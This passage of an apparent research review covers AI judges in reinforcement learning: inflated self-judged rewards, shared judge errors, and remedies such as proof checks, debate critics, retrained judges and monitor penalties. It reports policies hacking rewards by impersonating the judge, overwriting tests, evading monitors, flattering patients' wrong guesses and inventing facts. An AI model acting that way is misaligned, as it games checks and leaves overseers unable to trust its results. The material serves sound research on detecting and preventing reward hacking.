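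Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a similar loop on school mathematics, where true accuracy is easy to measure. Qwen3-4B answered questions, judged its answers without an answer key, and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

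Other models also became more likely to accept the policy's wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The increase was largest for the policy's own model and smallest for Llama, as one would expect if related models share more weaknesses. Gemma's figure had less room to rise. But every row showed an increase, so the policy had not learned only to produce answers that its own model favors. The new wrong answers were shorter and cleaner than the old ones, and their errors were in the arithmetic.

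Studies of evaluation have found that judges favour their own answers and those of related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and found this preference in most of the pairs it tested. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers better than other models' 73% of the time, when they were actually better 66% of the time.

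The effect of this preference on training depends on which answers the judge compares. In GRPO, every sample in a group comes from the policy, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to all of them cancels out. The same bonus would distort a training set that mixes the policy's answers with another model's. A judge's bias towards its own mistakes does not cancel out, because it favours some of the policy's samples over others. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found this bias in the three larger models it tested, which were more accurate judges overall but lost more accuracy on questions that they had answered wrongly themselves.

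Zhou cut the judge's false-positive rate from 72% to 1% by making it write down its own answer before using the one it had to grade. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself, while the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, solved about 20%. A judge with the same ability and the same room to reason as the policy would often reach the same wrong answer.

### When self-judging still improves a model

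How much a policy can gain from judging itself depends largely on how accurate it already is. When Zuo et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. He et al. found that Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 with majority voting, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

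High policy accuracy also limits inflation. Zhou measures inflation as the judge's acceptance rate minus true accuracy, so it can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the 4B policy could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time on a related test, and inflation after training was only about 9 points, compared with 74 when it could not.

Short training on a small set of problems is safer than long training on a large one. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the policy exploited the reward with 512 or more. The small sets changed the policy less overall, so it could become overconfident about a few answers without becoming overconfident on other problems.

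The policy improved on two competition benchmarks even when nearly all of the majority labels in a set of 32 problems were wrong. Those labels can't have taught it correct answers. He et al. think that training made the policy more likely, on problems in general, to give the answer it already favored, which helps whenever that answer is right. As with the gains from coin-toss rewards, the improvement doesn't show that the labels were useful.

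Self-judging can keep working for longer when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution takes only arithmetic. He et al. had Qwen3 models solve these puzzles and judge their own solutions. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

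### A little outside checking

The majority answer among a policy's samples can also be checked by a more trustworthy method. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) translate the question and its majority answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and try to prove the answer correct. This takes only one check per group of samples. If the proof succeeds, samples with that answer receive the reward. If it fails, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers.

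The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Policy | Majority vote | Vote with proof check | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The proof check did about as well as correct labels, although only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The figure for a language-model judge was 75.9%. Lean itself is reliable, but translating a question into Lean can change its meaning.

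Another result in the same experiment makes the gains over majority voting less certain. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the majority answer even when the proof fails, and it scored up to 7 points lower than plain majority voting. They attribute the drop to rewarding unproven answers, but this version should give exactly the same rewards as majority voting, since it rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds. The difference must come from chance or some detail of the setup, and it is larger than any gain in the table.

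Even an unreliable check can help if it only changes how much each sample's vote counts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used a tool-based verifier, and only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that giving verified samples more weight beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while discarding the samples that failed verification made results worse.

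A developer can also get correct labels for some of the questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose which 20% of the training problems to label. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 32.03 with majority voting alone, 32.15 when the labeled problems were chosen at random, 37.07 when they were targeted, and 41.14 when every problem was labeled.

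Labeling randomly chosen problems barely helped because most of the wrong majorities remained, and training still collapsed. The targeted method trains a small classifier to predict which majority answers are reliable. It keeps those answers, requests labels where a wrong majority would distort the advantages most, and drops the other doubtful problems. In the ten-sample example, the question would be a good candidate for a label because the two columns of advantages differ so much.

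Dropping doubtful problems probably accounts for part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with bought labels, even randomly chosen labels gave better results than the same labels combined with majority answers for the other 80% of the problems.

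## How can the judge be checked and training protected?

Trusted labels for some of the questions can correct some of a policy's mistaken votes. Such labels can also show, before training, which errors a judge makes and how often.

### Testing the judge on the policy's own samples

The test should use answers from the policy the developer is about to train, because a judge's error rates depend on where the answers come from.

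1. Draw answers to a sample of the training prompts, and have experts, a program or a much stronger model label them.
2. Run the judge exactly as in training, and calculate its true-positive and false-positive rates separately, for easy prompts and for hard ones.
3. Check how often the judge ranks a better answer above a worse one to the same prompt.
4. For each suspected flaw, such as a weakness for confident prose, measure exposure: how often the policy writes such answers and how often the judge accepts them.

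A figure pooled over all prompts overstates the accuracy of the judge in step 3. In Iyengar's data on software agents, the judge scored a correct fix above a wrong one 79% of the time when pairs were pooled across all bugs, but 75% when both fixes were for the same bug.

Step 4 takes little compute compared with training. Egashira and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 640 questions to find out how common certain phrases were and whether they tended to appear in correct answers. This took 10,240 samples, about 8% as many as one of their training runs.

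The number of labels limits what the test can show. The usual 95% margin of error for the false-positive rate is

margin = 1.96 × √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / number of bad samples)

If a judge accepts 5% of 400 bad samples, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true FPR could plausibly be 3% or 7%. This difference matters because selection depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR. With a TPR of 90%, the ratio is 30 if the FPR is 3% and 13 if it is 7%. On a prompt with a 2% solve rate, at most 38% of accepted answers would be good at the lower FPR and 21% at the higher one. Collecting 400 bad samples from a policy that is right 80% of the time also requires generating about 2,000 answers.

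The margin is wider if many of the samples answer the same prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to one prompt had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, eight answers to each of 50 prompts give as much information as 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 85, independent samples, and the margin grows to 4.6 points. It is better to measure error rates by labeling one answer to each of many prompts, but the ranking check needs a different sample, with several answers per prompt.

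A test of this size will probably also miss an error that affects only one bad sample in 10,000. The test would need about 30,000 bad samples to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

Developers can search for a judge's rare errors instead of waiting for them to turn up. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short strings a judge would wrongly accept. The strings it found raised the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi call this an upper bound because a policy may never write those strings. Judges based on Llama wrongly accepted more realistic strings 27.5–58% of the time, and those based on Qwen or Gemma did so at most 23% of the time.

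Ordinary samples are enough to find errors that are concentrated in a few places. In the study of Python problems with weak tests, 16 samples per problem predicted on which problems training would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those rewards. The errors in the tests were systematic, and the policy had not learned to exploit them.

Testing the judge before training isn't enough, because the policy's answers change during training and the results don't stay valid for long. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the judge's error rates again at the end, using samples from the policy.

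### When more verdicts help

If the test finds too many errors, one remedy is to ask for several verdicts on each answer and take the majority. This helps only if most of the verdicts are right on most answers.

Iyengar gives each answer its own probability of acceptance and works out what happens to the precision ceiling, the highest success rate that more samples can reach. Let TPR₁ and FPR₁ be the rates for a single verdict, and TPRₖ and FPRₖ those for the majority of k verdicts. The majority lowers the ceiling if

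FPRₖ / FPR₁ > TPRₖ / TPR₁

In words, voting does harm if it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Suppose 30% of wrong answers each have an 80% chance of fooling the judge, and the rest never do. The judge then accepts 24% of wrong answers on a single verdict. Taking the majority of a great many verdicts raises this to nearly 30%, a factor of 1.25, because those that usually fool the judge are now almost always accepted. If the judge accepts each correct answer with a probability of 70%, voting raises that to nearly 100%, a factor of 1.43, and the ceiling rises. If that probability is already 90%, the factor is only 1.11 and the ceiling falls.

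Real judges produced both results. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from eight.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false acceptances | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in true acceptances | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | lower on 61% of problems | higher on 86% of questions |
| Average ceiling | about 72% either way | 57% to 64% |
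| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting made those answers more likely to be accepted. On the science questions, most judges rejected most of the wrong answers, and voting overruled the minority that accepted them.

Even where voting helps, the money may be better spent elsewhere. Iyengar assumed that a judge's verdict costs as much as a new answer. On the science questions, always buying nine verdicts gave a result 3.8 points below the best use of the budget, compared with 2.6 points below for always buying one.

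### Nine judges with two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that using judges from different companies barely made their errors less alike. The panel of nine models from seven families judged four tasks. Three were about inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 people set the answers. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

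| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On the other tasks, the nine were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges. Five judges were already equivalent to almost 2.0.

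The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, except for one method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

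Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Picking the best single judge takes labelled data, so a developer without labels may still prefer a panel. Kohli tested natural errors on fixed questions and did not test training.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

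A strong judge is often too slow to score every sample in training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used one only when a fast reward model's uncertainty was high. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, compared two answers and estimated how much the pair differed from its training data. If that estimate exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judged the pair instead.

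On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 only the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy to 91.6% and took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 seconds for sending every pair. Sending the same number of random pairs raised accuracy to 89.1%.

The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the method to train a policy. The table shows three tests of the trained policies.

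| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

This experiment tested natural errors on unfamiliar answers in a short run, with one pass through about 20,000 prompts. The method can't correct errors the reward model makes confidently. If the policy learned to exploit a flaw using answers similar to the reward model's training data, those answers would never reach the stronger judge.

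A simpler rule uses the first judge's verdict to decide whether a second judge should check a case. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected, improved the trained policy by 2.6–2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. TinyV targets false negatives, but it can add false positives because it can only turn rejections into acceptances. The study did not report how many it added.

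### Removing contradictory preferences

A judge that compares answers in pairs can contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can satisfy all three preferences. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each preference as an arrow between two answers, removes conflicts until no loops remain, and turns the result into rewards. It reports more stable training and a better policy than with strong existing methods.

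Loops indicate inconsistent verdicts. A judge that chose at random for every pair would produce a loop in a quarter of all groups of three, while one that always preferred the longer answer would produce none, because length puts any group of answers in a consistent order. Removing loops can therefore reduce the effect of inconsistent verdicts, the problem the method was tested on, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias. The method also needs pairwise comparisons, which take more compute than separate scores in large groups.

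### Training with a critic

Another approach is to help the judge find mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Each debate round had three steps.

1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a critique of it.
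3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.

If the share of votes for the solution is r, the solution gets a reward of r and the critique gets 1 − r. Training therefore improves the critic along with the solver. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, explain that the developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the policy's ability to write solutions, so it doesn't matter if the critic lies as long as the solutions get better.

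Without a critic, the policy soon exploited the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the policy's accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy's accuracy levelled off.

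The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two. The fact that accuracy lasted with debate probably matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer with no answer key can't tell which checkpoint was the best.

The method is slower and harder to run. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. The limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

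Switching off its reasoning weakened the judge, and the critic then often won by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more accurate and raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. Using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

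These experiments were more realistic than tests with planted triggers because the policy had found and exploited the errors by itself. But they covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific wrong step. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge. They suggest that the problems in that study were too easy for the policy.

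### Retraining the judge

A developer who finds an exploitable error can add examples of it to the judge's training data. Gupta and Joshi report the clearest test of this, in which Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned a judge to reject strings it had wrongly accepted. Before that, their policy had often collapsed into empty answers. With the retrained judge, the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had pushed up the average. Eight runs on two datasets had collapsed with the original judge, and none of them did with the retrained one.

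A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75–31% of the time. The developer may therefore have to repeat the search and retraining as the policy changes, and remeasure the judge's error rates each time. The result comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

The data used to retrain a judge matters a great deal. Li and colleagues retrained the judge on strings that had fooled it, whereas Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning had made their judge easier to exploit.

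### Alternating with a trusted judge

If using a trusted judge at every step is impractical, a developer can use it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this with the planted errors in their arithmetic experiments, switching between the faulty checker and an exact one.

For errors that had made accuracy stall, using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to keep accuracy rising, though more slowly than with an exact checker throughout. For the trigger word "python", which had led the policy to invent the output of mock code, using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required the exact checker on every second step. That halves the use of the exact checker, but may save nothing overall if the faulty judge also takes a lot of resources to run.

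In most cases, the policy kept writing the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once every answer contained the trigger, the policy learned only from the exact checker's steps.

The experiment covers exploitable errors on a single task, with a trusted checker that never made a mistake. A stronger language model used as the checker could share some of the faulty judge's errors.

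### Deciding when to stop

None of these methods removes every error, so a developer also needs to notice when training has stopped helping. The training reward can't show this. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak rubric judge, the reward kept rising after real improvement had stopped.

Periodically measuring a reference reward on a fixed set of prompts can show whether it is diverging from the training reward. Because a reference panel like theirs is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. They calculate it in three steps.

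1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and draw ten answers to each prompt.
2. Calculate how likely the policy is to write each of these answers with the rubric in its instructions, and how likely without it.
3. Take the average difference in log-probability per token:

gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these answers when given the rubric. A gap of −0.1 means that each token is typically about 10% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops moving or reverses direction, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria.

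In all four runs with rubrics, the gap had a correlation of 0.91–0.97 with the reference reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, so a developer who stopped at that peak would have stopped at about the right time. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise smoothly together tend to be highly correlated. All four runs also started from the same model.

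The signal was tested on the natural errors of a judge that gave too much credit. It can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving up to the last checkpoint, even in medicine, where the overall quality of the answers had declined.

### Penalties from a separate monitor

A monitor looks for cheating instead of scoring quality, and the developer can reduce the reward of any answer it flags. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on three tasks that each had a loophole in the reward. In the programming task, the policy could overwrite the tests that checked its code. One monitor was a large language model, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

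Simple penalties gave little protection, and most of the programming runs still ended in cheating. The policy learned to cheat in ways that the monitors missed. Simulated monitors with random errors, right only 70% or 90% of the time, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

The rewards explain why random errors did so little harm. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the published averages imply that a flagged answer lost 3 points. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt by a policy with a 35% solve rate earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25 points. Honest attempts then earn more, as long as the monitor stays that accurate. At a solve rate of 20%, about where the policy started, cheating and honest attempts both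 earn 0.8 points.

A higher solve rate should therefore make a monitor more effective. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on easier problems ended in cheating, compared with all runs on hard problems. This agrees with the earlier finding that policies exploited a judge only on hard prompts.

Four language models were about equally accurate as monitors before training, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during it. Evasion also carried over from one monitor to another. On runs where the monitor's accuracy had fallen by 43%, the accuracy of three models not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second monitor can therefore miss much of what the first one misses, as Kohli's correlations also suggest.

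Weak penalties did not stop the cheating. The strongest penalties made avoiding the monitor the main way to earn reward, and in 40% of runs with one such setting, the policy ended up writing almost only wrong answers. With probes, dropping flagged answers from training was safer than penalising them, because the policy did not learn to change its activations to avoid detection. The policy could still exploit mistakes the probe made from the start.

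Wong and colleagues then combined a lower threshold for flagging, easier problems and a stronger monitor on the other two tasks. In medical conversations, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, the combination reduced this behaviour to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In short biographies, it stopped the policy from inventing facts. A probe with similar changes worked in the medical task but hardly helped with the biographies. The evidence covers only exploitable errors in three tasks, for one small model.

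### Matching the remedy to the error

In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. For example, correcting rewards for known error rates helps with random errors but fails when the labels repeat the model's own mistakes. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

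The debate experiments add a much larger model, and Wong and colleagues add two tasks outside mathematics and programming, but neither study closes the gap in the evidence. A developer still has to choose a remedy based on the errors the first test finds. That test is worst at finding rare errors that a policy can learn to trigger, so a developer who finds no errors still needs a reference reward during training.
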